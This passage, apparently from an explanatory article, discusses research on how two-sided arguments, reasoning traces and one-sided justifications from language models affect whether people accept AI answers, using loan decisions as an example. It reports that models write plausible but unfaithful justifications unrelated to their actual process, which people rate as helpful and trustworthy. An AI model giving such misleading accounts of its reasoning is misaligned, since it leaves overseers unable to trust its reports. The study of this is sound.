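Palod and colleagues compare two-sided arguments to peer review, in which an editor weighs a paper's strengths against its weaknesses. On this view, comparing two cases takes a reader more thought than just deciding whether a one-sided justification sounds convincing. This is a conjecture, because the experiment didn't test why people judged as they did.

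The arguments against an answer might also contain useful information. In the paper's calculus example, the answer is right, and the case against it lists only mistakes that somebody could have made, such as forgetting to halve a result. When an answer is wrong, the case against it may point to the faulty step, which a reader can then check. If this is why two-sided arguments help, they will help only when the model writing them can find real faults.

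Seeing arguments against an answer doesn't seem to have made people more doubtful overall here, since people who saw both sides accepted 57.3% of the answers, the same share as people who saw no explanation. But in an older study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people were less confident with contrastive explanations, which are similar to two-sided arguments, than with passages retrieved from a search, both when they judged correctly and when they judged wrongly. Bansal and colleagues had a similar problem when they highlighted evidence for the other answer.

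For the loan officer, a two-sided text might list a low income as a reason to refuse the loan and eight years in the same job as a reason to approve it. But a language model can write objections to any decision, including a good one, and an officer who sees them on every file may stop reading them.

### Why ratings reveal so little here

Judging an explanation by how plausible it seems is even riskier when a language model writes it. A SHAP chart sometimes looks odd, which can reveal a fault, as the word "Posting" did in a LIME explanation. A language model asked to justify a refusal will write something sensible about income or missed payments, whatever the actual cause.

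Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications and only 56.5% of the traces. DeepSeek V3 had written the justifications after seeing only the problem and R1's answer, so it had no information about how R1 reached that answer, while the traces were at least part of the process. A developer who chose between the two by these ratings would pick the justifications, even though they revealed nothing about R1's process.

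The helpfulness ratings were also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. The paper's percentages imply that R1 was right in 55% of the cases where people found its trace helpful and 44% of the others. Despite this small difference, people accepted 87% of the answers in the first group and 36% in the second. With one-sided justifications, the answer was right in 51% of the cases where people found the text helpful and 47% of the others, so the ratings were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

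Trust ratings may have the same weakness. According to Palod and colleagues, a 2024 study by Manasi Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw one response at a time rated responses with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

To test a language model's explanations, the bank should therefore count how often three groups of officers accept right and wrong recommendations. One group sees only the recommendation, and another also sees the model's own explanation. The third, a placebo group, sees the recommendation with a justification of similar length, written by a second model that knows only the application and the decision. If the placebo group catches as many errors as the group with the model's own explanation, then getting the explanation from the model that made the recommendation doesn't help officers catch errors.
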